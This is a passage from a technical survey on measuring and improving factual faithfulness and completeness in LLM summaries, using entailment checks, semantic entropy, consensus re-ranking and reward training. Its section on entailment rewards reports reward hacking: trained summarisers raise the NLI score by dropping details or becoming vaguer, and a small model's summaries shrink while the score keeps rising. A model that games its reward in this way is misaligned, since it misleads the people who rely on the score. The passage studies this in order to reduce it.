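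The order matters because the added events can themselves be wrong. Yang and colleagues tested the system on conversations with a known list of facts to remember:

| Version | Known facts recovered | Accuracy of entries | Hallucinated answers to later questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single extraction | 54.0% | 92.6% | 25.1% |
| ProMem without the completeness check | 69.5% | 94.5% | 18.0% |
| ProMem without the NLI check | 80.8% | 93.4% | 21.4% |
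| Full ProMem | 81.4% | 94.7% | 17.4% |

The completeness check increased the share of known facts recovered by about 12 percentage points. The NLI check improved the accuracy of the entries by only 1.3 points, but it had a larger effect on the answers. It did not reduce the number of facts recovered, probably because the system tries to correct a bad entry before discarding it.

The completeness check uses similarity, so it could treat "Sarah turned down the job" as covering "Sarah accepted the job". The NLI check, like SummaC's comparison of sentence pairs, is likely to reject a correct entry that combines several turns, although the language model may then accept it.

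A rival system, MemOS, recovered more facts (84.8%) but was less accurate (86.3%). ProMem scores higher on the harmonic mean of the two figures (87.5 to 85.5), while MemOS scores higher on the minimum (84.8 to 81.4). MemOS also answered more questions correctly, 67.2% compared with 63.4%. That lead could come from recovering more facts, despite the errors, or from retrieving memories differently. When Yang and colleagues put ProMem's entries into MemOS, it answered 68.5% correctly, so the more accurate memory was at least as useful.

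### Omissions in medical notes

Omissions can be especially dangerous in medicine. Reiter cites a 2025 study in which Wu and colleagues examined language models' recommendations for 100 real cases. The models gave potentially seriously harmful responses in 23% of cases, and 76% of these were omissions. Research has concentrated on hallucination, the opposite error. Reiter searched the papers of a major 2025 conference on language processing and found 96 that mentioned "hallucination" and none that mentioned "omission". He also quotes Oukelman and colleagues (2025), who criticize the available datasets for the same imbalance.

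Munnangi, Swaminathan and colleagues (2024), in *FactEHR*, measured both directions on 2,168 clinical notes from three hospital systems. Four language models rewrote each note as a list of single facts, and GPT-4o judged entailment:

**fact precision = facts that follow from the note / all facts**

**fact recall = note sentences that follow from the facts / all note sentences**

The list was supposed to contain everything in the note, so the strict reverse check is appropriate. On the four types of note, GPT-4o's lists had a precision of 97.0% to 98.5% but a recall of only 78.1% to 88.9%. Llama 3 8B, a much smaller model, had a precision of 84.2% and a recall of 49.4% on notes about procedures. Some of the missing sentences were only stray numbers or formatting errors. But when medical experts reviewed 20 lists in detail, they found that only one was complete.

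A reverse check that uses a list of key facts as its reference can't detect the omission of a fact that is missing from the list. The number of facts per sentence also differed by a factor of up to 2.6 between models, so a completeness score depends on which model wrote the list. The entailment judge makes errors too. About one in seven of GPT-4o's "entailed" verdicts was wrong compared with the experts' labels, and in the reverse direction such an error means an omission goes undetected.

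Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, tested whether language models can find omissions in notes of medical consultations. They took notes they had checked against the transcripts and removed, added or altered one fact. They then tried eight ways of having a language model judge whole notes against the transcript. Depending on the method, the model ranked a note with an added or altered fact below the original 79% to 94% of the time, counting ties as half. For a note with a removed fact, it did so 50% to 63% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. Rewording the instructions and combining several votes did not make the judges usable. Fox and colleagues think the models miss omissions because an omission leaves no text to point to.

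Results improved when the model first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. The simplest version extracted about 62 facts per consultation and failed any note that did not fully cover them. This rejected 98.7% of the notes with nothing removed, since real notes rarely contain every detail. However, when notes were ranked by the share of facts they covered, the original ranked above the version with a fact removed 81.7% of the time. The score therefore works fairly well for re-ranking but badly for filtering, where a threshold that allowed 10% false alarms caught only 20.9% of the omissions.

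A more careful version removed weak facts from the list and graded the rest by severity. It caught 24.6% of the omissions with 2.7% false alarms. A single prompt that told the model to list and check the facts itself, and gave it more room to reason, caught 36.9% with 6.2% false alarms.

Both methods failed when the note still stated the removed fact elsewhere. About a third of the facts appeared in more than one place in the original notes. Strictly speaking, the methods were right to pass such a note, because it still entails the fact. But a doctor who looks for a finding in the examination section may miss it if it appears only in the conclusion.

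### Who decides what is important

People often disagree about which facts belong on the list. In *Artemis* (2020), five judges each chose up to three sentences from a document for a short summary. On average, only 1.3 sentences per document received at least three votes. In *TofuEval* (2024), annotators judged the relevance of summaries of interviews and council meetings. Even after several rounds of feedback, their agreement (kappa) was only 0.25 for interviews and 0.37 for meetings. Kappa for factual consistency with the source was higher for interviews (0.42) but slightly lower for meetings (0.34).

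Some of the disagreement is harmless. *Not Worth Mentioning?* (2026) describes annotators who marked the parts of a text that a summary mentions. One summary referred to a "family", while the text listed only its members, and the annotators chose different passages about the mother, though they did not disagree about whether the family mattered. Treating passages with the same meaning as interchangeable raised agreement by about six points. A list of key facts avoids much of this problem because the summary only has to entail each fact, in any wording.

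Disagreement about which facts are important can change which candidate wins. In the bridge example, if the person writing the list considers only the closure and the cracks essential, the short candidate has a completeness of 1.00 and wins under all four rules, even though the texts and entailment verdicts are the same.

Language models can also disagree about which details are important. When Fox and colleagues had two models grade the same details for importance, the models' agreement was barely above chance (kappa = 0.177). In a second test, with written grading instructions, kappa was 0.662. Writing the criteria down seems to help, but the second test also used a different pair of models and different details, so the instructions may not explain the whole improvement.

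A model and a clinician can also agree that an answer is incomplete but disagree about what is missing. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (DeLucia, Huang et al., 2026) compared language models with clinicians on whether answers to patients' medical questions were complete. When both judged an answer incomplete, they fully agreed on what was missing only 24.6% of the time. In one case, about exercise in pregnancy, the clinician wanted a warning about weights that could fall on the abdomen, while the model wanted one about conditions such as preeclampsia. On one of the two datasets, the models also wrote their own checklist for each question, and the resulting scores had a ROC AUC of 50% to 51%, no better than guessing. This task is harder than checking a summary because there is no source text to take the facts from.

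Another option is to infer which facts are important from what a model keeps in short summaries. *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models have a clear order of priority, which becomes visible as their summaries get longer. But for clinical trials, details of the study design and the statistical significance of the results appeared mainly in summaries of 100 words or more. A key-fact list based on the shortest summaries would probably omit both, even though a doctor deciding whether to trust a trial would want them.

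The importance of a fact also depends on the reader's purpose. Min and colleagues acknowledge that their categories don't account for this, since one reader of a medical paper may want to know about the treatment and another about the spread of the disease. In *MED-OMIT*, Schumacher, Rosenthal and colleagues (2025) weight each fact from a conversation between doctor and patient by how much it matters to a simulated diagnosis, and they report broad agreement with clinicians. An insurer reading the same record to decide what to pay for would need a different list of key facts.

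## Comparing candidates with one another

Every check so far compares a candidate with its source or with facts taken from the source. A program can also compare the candidates with each other. Details that a model invents should vary between samples because the source doesn't determine them, while details from the source should recur. If ten summaries of the Mill Lane article all say that repairs will take six weeks, but three add a cost and each gives a different figure, a reader can suspect the costs without having read the article.

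### Semantic entropy

Comparing the wording of the samples would exaggerate how much they vary, because a model can say the same thing in many ways. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, used two-way entailment to group answers by meaning before measuring the variation. Their measure, semantic entropy, takes four steps:

1. Sample several answers to the same question from one model.
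2. Put two answers in the same cluster if each entails the other.
3. Add up the probabilities of the answers in each cluster *c* to get p(c).
4. Compute the entropy of the clusters:

**semantic entropy = −Σ p(c) · ln p(c)**

The entropy is zero if all the answers have the same meaning and rises as the probability spreads over more meanings. Kuhn and colleagues illustrate this with two sets of answers to "What is the capital of France?"

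| Answers and their probabilities | Entropy of the wordings | Probabilities of the clusters | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris 0.5, Rome 0.4, London 0.1 | 0.94 | 0.5, 0.4, 0.1 | 0.94 |
| Paris 0.5, It's Paris 0.4, London 0.1 | 0.94 | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.33 |

In the second row, "Paris" and "It's Paris" form one cluster with probability 0.9. The semantic entropy is −(0.9 · ln 0.9 + 0.1 · ln 0.1), or about 0.33, so the model is much less uncertain than its varied wording suggests.

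The two-way entailment test here compares two outputs to determine whether they mean the same thing, without checking either against a source text. If the model answered "Rome" every time, the semantic entropy would be zero, whether or not that answer was correct.

The NLI model takes each answer together with the question as input, because an answer like "Paris" is not a statement and can't entail anything on its own. Kuhn and colleagues labelled 300 outputs by hand, and the model's judgements of whether answers had the same meaning matched their labels 92.7% of the time on one dataset and 95.5% on the other.

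They then tested whether semantic entropy could separate right answers from wrong ones, using ten answers per question from the 30-billion-parameter OPT model. The ROC AUC was 0.83 on trivia questions answered from memory and 0.77 on questions about a supplied passage. On the trivia questions, the ten answers had an average of 3.89 different meanings when the model was wrong and 1.89 when it was right. With a passage, the difference was much smaller, 1.77 compared with 1.27. Summarising is more like the task with a passage, so the lower ROC AUC is probably the better guide to how well semantic entropy would work on summaries.

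In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (*Nature*, 2024), Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues extended the tests to more models and subjects. They limit their claim to confabulations, their term for answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. For example, when asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model sometimes gives the right variant of a protein and sometimes a wrong one, even though only the random seed has changed.

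Semantic entropy had an average ROC AUC of 0.790 across 30 combinations of model and dataset, compared with 0.691 for entropy computed on the wording and 0.698 for a method that asks the model whether its own answer is true. The models were versions of LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral, which are far weaker than current ones. Farquhar and colleagues also left out the passages that came with some of the questions, because models given the passages made too few mistakes to study. The results therefore don't show how well the method would work on summaries, where the model always has the source.

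The clusters can also be too fine. LLaMA 2 was asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, and it sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The full date entails the year, but not vice versa, so the answers fell into different clusters and the method wrongly predicted a confabulation.

Semantic entropy is a property of the whole set of samples, so every candidate gets the same score and a re-ranker could not use it to pick a summary. A filter could still use it to reject all the summaries of an article.

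### Longer outputs

Whole summaries rarely entail each other, even when they are all faithful. One summary of the Mill Lane article may mention the cracks and leave out the length of the repairs, while another does the opposite. Neither entails the other, so they form separate clusters. Ten summaries with different selections of facts would have an entropy of 2.30, the maximum for ten equally likely samples, even if all were faithful.

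Farquhar and colleagues met this problem with biographies, where a resampled sentence might describe the person's family one time and their profession the next. They solved it by checking one claim at a time:

1. A language model splits the biography into factual claims.
2. For each claim, it writes questions that the claim would answer.
3. The original model answers each question three more times.
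4. The method computes the semantic entropy of these answers together with the original claim, then averages over the questions.

They tested this on 150 claims from biographies that GPT-4 had written of 21 little-documented people. The method detected false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true. Because GPT-4's probabilities were not available at the time, they used the share of samples in each cluster, which had worked about as well in their other tests. Since each claim gets its own score, this version could rank candidate summaries, but requires generating several more answers for every claim in every candidate.

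*Beyond Semantic Entropy* (2025) later changed the method to use graded similarity within and between clusters, so that two nearly equivalent answers no longer count as entirely different. It reports better results than semantic entropy on longer answers, but leaves outputs of several sentences for future work.

*Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) uses semantic entropy as a baseline, with GPT-4.1 judging entailment. It puts every chain of matching outputs into one cluster, so if A matches B and B matches C, then A and C share a cluster even if GPT-4.1 labels them different. This conflict would never arise if all judgements of equivalence were correct, but a judge that overlooks small differences could link outputs with quite different meanings and make the entropy too low.

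The most recent broad comparison, *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026), gives no simple ranking of such methods. It tested 16 hallucination detectors, including semantic entropy, on 17 datasets, including XSum. How well a detector worked depended on the task and on the model that produced the text. Collecting the evidence, such as extra samples, often took most of the computation. GPT-4o-mini labelled the outputs using reference answers. This is a weakness for XSum, where the references are journalists' summaries and most contain details missing from the articles.

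### Minimum Bayes risk selection

To choose a candidate, a program needs a separate agreement score for each one. Minimum Bayes risk selection provides this by picking the candidate that is closest, on average, to the others. "Risk" here means the expected loss from choosing a candidate when the ideal output is unknown. Other samples from the model stand in for the ideal output, and the loss is small when the candidate resembles them. For a candidate *y*, comparison summaries r₁ to rₙ and a similarity measure *u*:

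**agreement(y) = (1/n) · Σⱼ u(y, rⱼ)**

Soetedjo, Sakai and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Factuality through Consensus and Consistency in Summarization*, combined this with a check against the source. Their method, ConSUM, gives each candidate the score

**score(y) = w · Z(agreement) + (1 − w) · Z(source consistency)**

Z converts each score into the number of standard deviations it lies above or below the average for that article's candidates. The weight *w* defaults to 0.75, so agreement counts three times as much as consistency with the source.

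A shorter paper on the method, *Toward Factual Summarization through Consensus and Consistency*, gives an example with four candidates. The source reports that Blue Origin launched its New Shepard rocket and carried six tourists to the edge of space. The last column below contains the results of applying the formula to the example's scores.

| Candidate | Source consistency | Agreement | Combined score |
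|---|---|---|---|
| Rocket carried 6 tourists to space | 0.98 | 0.82 | 0.65 |
| Blue Origin launched New Shepard | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.12 |
| New Shepard launched with 6 people | 0.96 | 0.81 | 0.19 |
| Jeff Bezos' firm sent 6 tourists to space | 0.99 | 0.57 | −0.96 |

The fourth candidate has the highest source consistency, by a margin of 0.01, but the first has the highest agreement and the highest combined score. The fourth would win only if *w* were below about 0.24.

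The numbers seem to be illustrative. The first two candidates have an agreement of 0.90 with each other, although neither entails the other. The agreement scores include each candidate's perfect match with itself. Without those matches, the scores would be 0.76, 0.73, 0.74 and 0.42, in the same order.

The fourth candidate is true, since Jeff Bezos founded Blue Origin, but the source doesn't mention him, so rejecting it is right if summaries must be faithful to the source. However, agreement between candidates only shows that this one is unusual, and it would have penalised an unusual detail from the source in the same way.

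### How much agreement adds

In the full experiments, Soetedjo and colleagues generated 16 candidates and 64 separate comparison summaries for each article, or 1,024 comparisons per article. Comparing the candidates with the separate pool almost always worked better than comparing them only with each other. To measure similarity, they used MENLI, Chen and Eger's entailment-based metric. To measure consistency with the source, they used either FENICE or FIZZ, both of which split a summary into claims and test these against the source. The articles came from CNN/DailyMail and XSum, and the summarisers were BART, PEGASUS, T5 and Llama 3.

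The baselines were the summariser's ordinary output and re-ranking by source consistency alone. The table shows the summaries' FIZZ scores when FENICE was used for the source check, so the summaries were not selected with the same metric used to score them. The older models are BART, PEGASUS and T5 with random sampling.

| Articles and summariser | No re-ranking | Source check alone | Source check and agreement | Agreement alone |
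|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/DailyMail, older models | 39.4 | 55.8 | 52.4 | 47.3 |
| CNN/DailyMail, Llama 3 | 25.0 | 31.1 | 28.5 | 24.7 |
| XSum, older models | 16.9 | 28.8 | 27.8 | 26.2 |
| XSum, Llama 3 | 22.1 | 27.4 | 24.4 | 21.4 |

The combined score beat no re-ranking in every row, a gain that Soetedjo and colleagues emphasise. But the source check alone beat the combined score every time, and for Llama 3, agreement alone was slightly worse than no re-ranking. The comparison somewhat favours the source check, because FENICE and FIZZ work in similar ways. When FENICE and FIZZ swapped roles, adding agreement helped the older models on XSum, raising the FENICE rating from 64.7 to 66.7.

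Agreement helped more clearly on MENLI, which compared the chosen summaries with human-written ones. On CNN/DailyMail with the older models, MENLI's entailment score was 4.5 without re-ranking, 6.0 with FENICE alone and 10.4 with FENICE and agreement combined. However, the agreement scores also came from MENLI, so this metric favours the combination.

People's ratings avoid this problem. Three crowdworkers rated summaries of each of 50 CNN/DailyMail articles from 1 to 5:

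| Summary | Factuality | Informativeness | Average, including fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| FENICE and agreement | 4.87 | 4.30 | 4.63 |
| FIZZ and agreement | 4.77 | 3.99 | 4.48 |
| Agreement alone | 4.74 | 4.31 | 4.57 |
| No re-ranking | 4.79 | 4.19 | 4.56 |
| Human-written reference | 4.57 | 3.32 | 3.92 |

Combining agreement with FENICE scored highest for factuality, but only 0.08 points above no re-ranking, and agreement alone scored slightly below no re-ranking. The crowdworkers did not rate summaries chosen by FENICE alone, so we can't tell from the ratings whether agreement added anything to the source check. The reported rank correlation between crowdworkers, 0.703, is inflated because it uses only the two workers who agreed most on each article.

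The best weight also varied. On XSum, the combination with FENICE did best at *w* = 0.25, averaged over several metrics, while the one with FIZZ did best with agreement alone. A developer would need to tune the weight for each kind of text and checker.

### Training a summariser on agreement

Producing and comparing dozens of summaries for every article takes a lot of computation. *BRIDO* (Lee, Goka and Ko, 2025) moves this work into training. It builds on BRIO, an earlier method that generates candidates for each training article, ranks them by ROUGE against the human-written summary, and trains the model to give higher-ranked candidates a higher probability. BRIO's training teaches the model to imitate human-written summaries, including their unsupported details.

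BRIDO ranks the candidates mainly by how much they resemble each other. With *N* candidates S₁ to S_N, a human-written reference S* and ROUGE as the similarity measure *R*, the score is

**score(Sᵢ) = [Σ over j ≠ i of R(Sᵢ, Sⱼ) + α · R(Sᵢ, S\*)] / (N − 1 + α)**

The weight α controls how much the reference affects the ranking. At α = 0 the ranking depends only on agreement between candidates, and as α grows, it approaches BRIO's. Lee and colleagues argue that a masked fact has one correct value and almost unlimited wrong ones, so the correct value should be the most common guess if the context is enough to infer it.

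They used 32 candidates per article and measured faithfulness mainly with G-Eval's 1-to-5 rating of consistency with the source. The best version of BRIDO scored 3.91 on XSum and 4.62 on CNN/DailyMail, compared with 3.68 and 4.45 for BRIO, gains of 6.25% and 3.82%.

Agreement accounts for only part of these gains, because Lee and colleagues also tuned other training settings. With the same settings, switching from ranking by the reference alone to ranking by agreement alone raised the scores from 3.77 to 3.89 and from 4.52 to 4.58, or by about 3% and 1%. The best version used α = 31, which gives the reference as much weight as all the other candidates together.

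BRIDO did less well on CNN/DailyMail under a second metric, QAFactEval, which uses question answering. The original BART model scored 80.6, BRIO 65.9 and BRIDO with agreement alone 75.5. The BRIDO version with the highest G-Eval score reached only 70.6. Lee and colleagues attribute BART's lead partly to its copying more from the article, which raises QAFactEval scores. That is plausible, but they did not collect human ratings, so it is unclear whether BRIDO's summaries are more faithful than those of the BART model it started from.

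ROUGE is also a crude measure of agreement. "Repairs will take six weeks" and "Repairs will take eight weeks" share four of their five words, so ROUGE gives them a high score even though they disagree about how long repairs will take, a difference that two-way entailment would detect.

### Combining sentences from several candidates

Choosing a whole summary means accepting its bad sentences along with its good ones. Malon and Zhu (2024), in *Self-Consistent Decoding for More Factual Open Responses*, instead select one sentence at a time by voting. The model samples several versions of the next sentence, and the method keeps the one whose words occur in the most other versions. The model then continues from that sentence.

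Crowdworkers checked Malon and Zhu's summaries of 50 news articles. On CNN/DailyMail, they found no error in 74.7% of the sentences, compared with 69.0% for beam search, and the share with unsupported additions fell from 8.5% to 4.6%. On XSum, the share without errors barely changed, at 74.1% compared with 73.9%. Unsupported additions fell from 7.7% to 6.1%, but contradictions rose from 0.8% to 2.5%. This fits the idea that invented additions vary more than misreadings do, though there were few contradictions.

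Wang, Wang and Xu (2026), in *Decoupling Generation and Selection for Budget-Constrained Faithful Summarization*, generate 12 complete summaries and pool their sentences. They score each sentence for coverage of the source, using word overlap, and for support by the source, using MiniCheck. A selection program then chooses three sentences that score well without repeating each other. In the general form of the method, uᵢ is the combined score of sentence *i*, Rᵢⱼ is the similarity of sentences *i* and *j*, and the program looks for the set of at most *B* sentences that maximises

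**Σ uᵢ − α · Σ Rᵢⱼ**

where the second sum runs over all pairs of chosen sentences and α sets the penalty for repetition. Their main version replaces this formula with a related measure that also rewards quality and variety. The program finally arranges the chosen sentences in the order of the matching source sentences.

Unlike ConSUM, this method gives no credit for agreement among summaries. Wang and colleagues expect supported content to recur across summaries, but they remove exact duplicates and judge each sentence against the source. The method can therefore choose a well-supported detail that appears in only one of the 12 summaries.

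The gains were largest on Multi-News, where each summary covers several articles. For the summariser PRIMERA, the MiniCheck score rose from 63.1 to 85.4, but MiniCheck had also helped choose the sentences, so the rise in AlignScore from 53.3 to 71.3 is better evidence. For BART on CNN/DailyMail, where there was less room for improvement, AlignScore rose from 91.6 to 94.6 and ROUGE-1 fell from 44.1 to 39.2.

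In a blind comparison of 100 pairs of CNN/DailyMail summaries, annotators preferred the pooled summary 61 times and the ordinary one 26 times. They rated the pooled summaries 4.47 out of 5 for consistency, compared with 4.03 for the ordinary ones. Only one annotator judged each pair, so the comparison doesn't show how often annotators would agree. The preference may also partly reflect the three-sentence limit, since shorter summaries have less room for errors.

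The pooled summaries scored slightly lower for coherence (4.36 compared with 4.42). Joining sentences from different summaries can also create pronoun errors like the one in the Station Road bridge example, where "it" refers to the wrong bridge, even if each sentence was correct in its original summary. Scoring sentences separately can't detect these errors, so the finished summary needs another check against the source.

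### When most candidates share an error

Agreement among candidates is a good sign of accuracy only if their errors differ. A summariser that misreads an ambiguous sentence may misread it the same way in most of its samples, and the summaries with the misreading then get higher agreement scores.

The combined score in ConSUM doesn't necessarily prevent this. Suppose five summaries of the Mill Lane article are identical except that four give eight weeks for the repairs and one correctly gives six. Let agreement be 1 between summaries with the same figure and 0 otherwise, and suppose the source check is perfect:

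| Repair time | Candidates | Agreement | Z | Source consistency | Z | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks (wrong) | 4 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | 0.25 |
| Six weeks (correct) | 1 | 0.2 | −2.0 | 1 | 2.0 | −1.00 |

The wrong figure wins even though the source check identified it with certainty. When a score takes only two values, Z depends on how many candidates have each value, not on how far apart the values are. The two checks therefore give equal and opposite scores, and the one with more weight decides. Real scores vary more, but the example shows the danger of giving agreement a weight of 0.75. Rejecting candidates that fail the source check before comparing the rest would avoid the problem, as long as the source check catches the error.

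In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how often models repeat the same error. They had models answer science and trivia questions, then sampled 15 more answers to each question. They called an error self-consistent if all 16 answers entailed each other. As the models got larger, varying errors became much less common, while self-consistent errors stayed about as frequent or increased slightly. Checking whether a model's answers agree therefore misses a growing share of the remaining errors.

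Semantic entropy had a ROC AUC of 0.82 to 0.92 on varying errors but only 0.36 to 0.54 on self-consistent ones. The low figures follow almost directly from the definition, because answers that all mean the same thing have zero entropy. *Semantic Energy* (2025) makes the same criticism with an example in which a model repeats a wrong answer five times and semantic entropy marks it as reliable.

Using a second model could help. Llama 3.1 70B consistently repeated the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. Tan and colleagues therefore trained a small classifier on a second model's internal activations as it processed the first model's answer. For self-consistent errors by Qwen2.5-7B on science questions, adding Llama 3.1 70B as the second model raised the ROC AUC from 0.825 to 0.879. For summaries, a simpler option would be to take the comparison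 summaries from several models, although a badly worded source could still mislead all of them.

The assumption also fails when a correct detail is rare. If only one of 16 summaries mentions that the footpath under Mill Lane bridge will stay open, the detail lowers that summary's agreement with the others, just as an invented cost would. A key-fact list that included the footpath would instead favour that summary.

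It is unclear how much this matters in practice. In the ConSUM ratings, crowdworkers found summaries chosen by agreement alone slightly more informative than those without re-ranking (4.31 compared with 4.19), so agreement did not appear to favour vaguer summaries. But the summaries were of news articles, which usually put the main facts first, and the crowdworkers gave a general rating instead of checking for particular facts. When the source is a medical note, only one or two candidates might include a safety-critical finding, and selection by agreement could choose a summary that omits it.

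## When the entailment score becomes the target

Re-ranking applies the entailment score to summaries that already exist. A developer can also train a summariser to score highly, or steer it towards a high score during generation. Both methods optimise for the score much more strongly than re-ranking does. Maynez and colleagues warned in 2020 that a system could pass an entailment test without summarising well. Researchers use the term reward hacking for cases where the score rises but the summaries do not improve.

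### An entailment reward

Reinforcement learning gives a model's outputs numerical rewards and trains the model to produce outputs with high rewards more often. Pasunuru and Bansal (2018) rewarded a summariser for ROUGE and for entailment, both measured against a human-written summary. *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback* (Roit, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) measured entailment against the article instead. This suits XSum, where most human-written summaries are unfaithful to their articles.

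They started from T5, a language model that had already learned to write XSum summaries by imitating human-written ones. Each new summary earned this reward:

**reward = (1 − α) · log P(entailed | premise = article, hypothesis = summary) + α · Σ log(p₀ / p)**

The sum runs over the words of the summary. For each word, p is its probability under the model in training, and p₀ is its probability under the starting model. The sum turns negative when the model in training gives high probability to words that were unlikely under the starting model. This Kullback–Leibler (KL) penalty keeps the trained model close to the starting one so that it does not lose its ability to summarise.

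Suppose a change to the model raises the entailment probability from 0.5 to 0.9 and makes one word of the summary four times as likely. With α = 0.2, the entailment term rises by 0.47 and the penalty rises by 0.28, so training reinforces the change. If the change made two words four times as likely, the penalty would rise by 0.55 and training would discourage it.

Roit and colleagues trained one version with a strong penalty (α = 0.2) and one with a weak penalty (α = 0.1). The weak-penalty version also sampled its words more randomly, so the penalty may not explain the whole difference. For comparison, they trained another model only on the XSum summaries that the NLI model had accepted. Three people judged each model's summaries of 100 articles and had to answer "no" for even a slight fault.

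| | Ordinary training | Filtered training data | Reward, strong penalty | Reward, weak penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailed, according to the NLI model | 63.9% | 74.5% | 83.2% | 94.7% |
| Supported by the article, according to people | 27.3% | 31.3% | 39.0% | 56.6% |
| Contains what matters, according to people | 61.6% | 61.3% | 70.6% | 78.0% |
| Concise, according to people | 35.0% | 34.3% | 45.3% | 61.0% |
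| ROUGE-1 | 45.3 | 43.8 | 44.8 | 41.8 |
| Length in words | 21.7 | 20.7 | 20.1 | 17.7 |
| Share of words that occur in the article | 68.9% | 69.2% | 72.1% | 75.0% |

With the weak penalty, the share of summaries that people judged to be supported by the source doubled, rising by 29 points. The NLI score rose by 31 points, so most of its gain was real. Filtering the training data raised the NLI score by 11 points but the human figure by only 4, which is within the margin of error.

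The NLI score still greatly overestimated how many summaries were faithful. By majority vote, people found unsupported content in 39 of the 100 weak-penalty summaries. In 28 of these, it was a small addition such as a name, number or job title. For example, one article mentioned Kevin O'Malley without giving his job, and the summary correctly called him an ambassador. The NLI model had accepted most of these additions, so more training on its scores could not have removed them.

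### What the reward did to length and copying

The weak-penalty summaries were about four words shorter than the original model's. They used more of the article's vocabulary but did not copy long passages. A measure close to the average length of a run of copied words rose only from 0.79 to 0.98 words.

Roit and colleagues tracked the summaries of individual articles through training with the strong penalty and examined 60 cases where the NLI verdict flipped, mostly from "not entailed" to "entailed". In 27 cases the summary had dropped a detail such as a place, a time or the reason for an arrest. In 13 it had become more general. For example, astronauts who "have landed in Florida" became astronauts who "have returned to Earth", and Afghan forces that had "repelled" a Taliban advance were now only "battling" the Taliban. The model had therefore learned to avoid errors partly by saying less.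 At this level, people still rated the shorter summaries better at including what mattered.

Roit and colleagues got their main results from a T5 with 11 billion parameters, but the same method failed with a smaller model. When they trained a version with 220 million parameters under the same settings, its summaries shrank to half the length of the human-written ones while the entailment score kept rising. They suggest that the KL penalty protects less against this when the starting model is small, because a small model does not give uninformative summaries a low enough probability.

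### Scoring unfinished summaries

A summary receives its entailment reward only once it is complete. Scoring unfinished summaries could catch an error where it begins, but a fragment such as "Former goalkeeper" is neither true nor false, and NLI models are trained on complete sentences.

Sridhar and Visser (2022), in *Improved Beam Search for Hallucination Mitigation in Abstractive Summarization*, worked around this by quickly completing every partial summary at each step of beam search and testing the completed version against the article. Their system then ranks the partial summaries by a weighted average of the entailment probability and the summariser's own probability. For one article, all five candidates from a run without the entailment term said that the tennis player Venus Williams had died in a car crash, although the person who died was someone else. None of the candidates made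 this error when entailment was given a weight of 0.2.

The overall results were weaker than this example. On CNN/DailyMail, the SummaC-Conv score fell from 0.524 to between 0.439 and 0.449. Four annotators rated the summaries slightly more faithful than those from ordinary beam search (3.48 out of 5 compared with 3.37), but on only 50 articles. One likely problem is that when the guessed ending contains an error, the system penalises a beginning that was fine.

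In *PrefixNLI*, Harary, Hirsch and colleagues (2025) trained an NLI model to judge the beginning of a summary directly. They count a beginning as entailed if the source entails some sensible way of finishing it. To make training data, they located the first error in each unfaithful summary, then labeled beginnings that stop before the error as entailed and those that include it as not entailed.

A language model gives each possible next word a score, and a higher score means a higher probability. The system adds each likely word to the summary so far and finds the entailment probability *p* of the result. If *p* is below 0.5, it lowers the word's score:

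**new score = old score + λ · log(p / (1 − p))**

With λ = 1, this multiplies the word's weight by p/(1 − p). In the paper's example, the summariser has written "Former goalkeeper" and ranks "Jeremy" highest as the next word, but the article supports "Nicky". Suppose the summariser gives "Jeremy" a probability of 0.6 and "Nicky" 0.4, and that *p* is 0.1 for "Jeremy". The weight of "Jeremy" falls to a ninth of its original value, or 0.067. After rescaling, "Nicky" has a probability of 0.86. Words with *p* above 0.5 keep their scores, so a word gains nothing from an even higher *p*. This leaves less room for reward hacking than a reward that keeps rising with *p*.

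Harary and colleagues tested the method on 2,500 articles each from XSum and CNN/DailyMail. To measure faithfulness they used MiniCheck and GPT-4.1, neither of which had guided the writing. The table shows the results for two Llama models, without and with the method:

| Articles and size of summariser | Sentences supported (MiniCheck) | GPT-4.1 rating | ROUGE-L | Seconds per summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
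| XSum, 1 billion parameters | 66.7% → 74.8% | 2.53 → 3.13 | 14.4 → 13.6 | 1.7 → 4.8 |
| XSum, 8 billion | 81.5% → 87.0% | 3.63 → 3.84 | 14.9 → 14.5 | 5.3 → 7.2 |
| CNN/DailyMail, 1 billion | 71.7% → 79.2% | 3.23 → 3.41 | 18.9 → 19.8 | 1.9 → 5.7 |
| CNN/DailyMail, 8 billion | 87.9% → 90.8% | 3.87 → 3.90 | 19.0 → 18.9 | 6.8 → 9.2 |

With guessed endings instead, as in the 2022 approach, the smallest summariser scored 70.9% on XSum and took 114 seconds per summary. With direct scoring, a 3-billion-parameter summariser reached 82.4%, slightly above the unaided 8-billion-parameter one, in about the same time. ROUGE-L, which compares a summary's word order with that of a human-written one, hardly changed for the larger models. The main measures do not include length or copying, so some of the gain could have come from safer, less informative summaries.

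### Preferences instead of raw scores

In *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics* (May 2026), Ye, Santos-Rodriguez and Simpson report that they first tried raw metric scores as a reward and gave up. The summariser often lost abilities it had already learned unless both it and the metric were large, which made training extremely expensive. Different metrics also use different scales, so a developer who wants to add up their raw scores has to choose weights by hand.

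Their method reduces the scores to preferences:

1. The summariser writes two similar summaries of a document, so that they differ in facts more than in style.
2. Two cheap metrics score both: SummaC-Conv and SBERTScore, which measures similarity in meaning to the source.
3. If the metrics prefer different summaries, the method discards the pair. This removed 27% to 37% of pairs.
4. Training makes the preferred summary more probable relative to the other.

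Only the order of the two scores matters, so a summary with a freakishly high score gains no more than one that wins narrowly.

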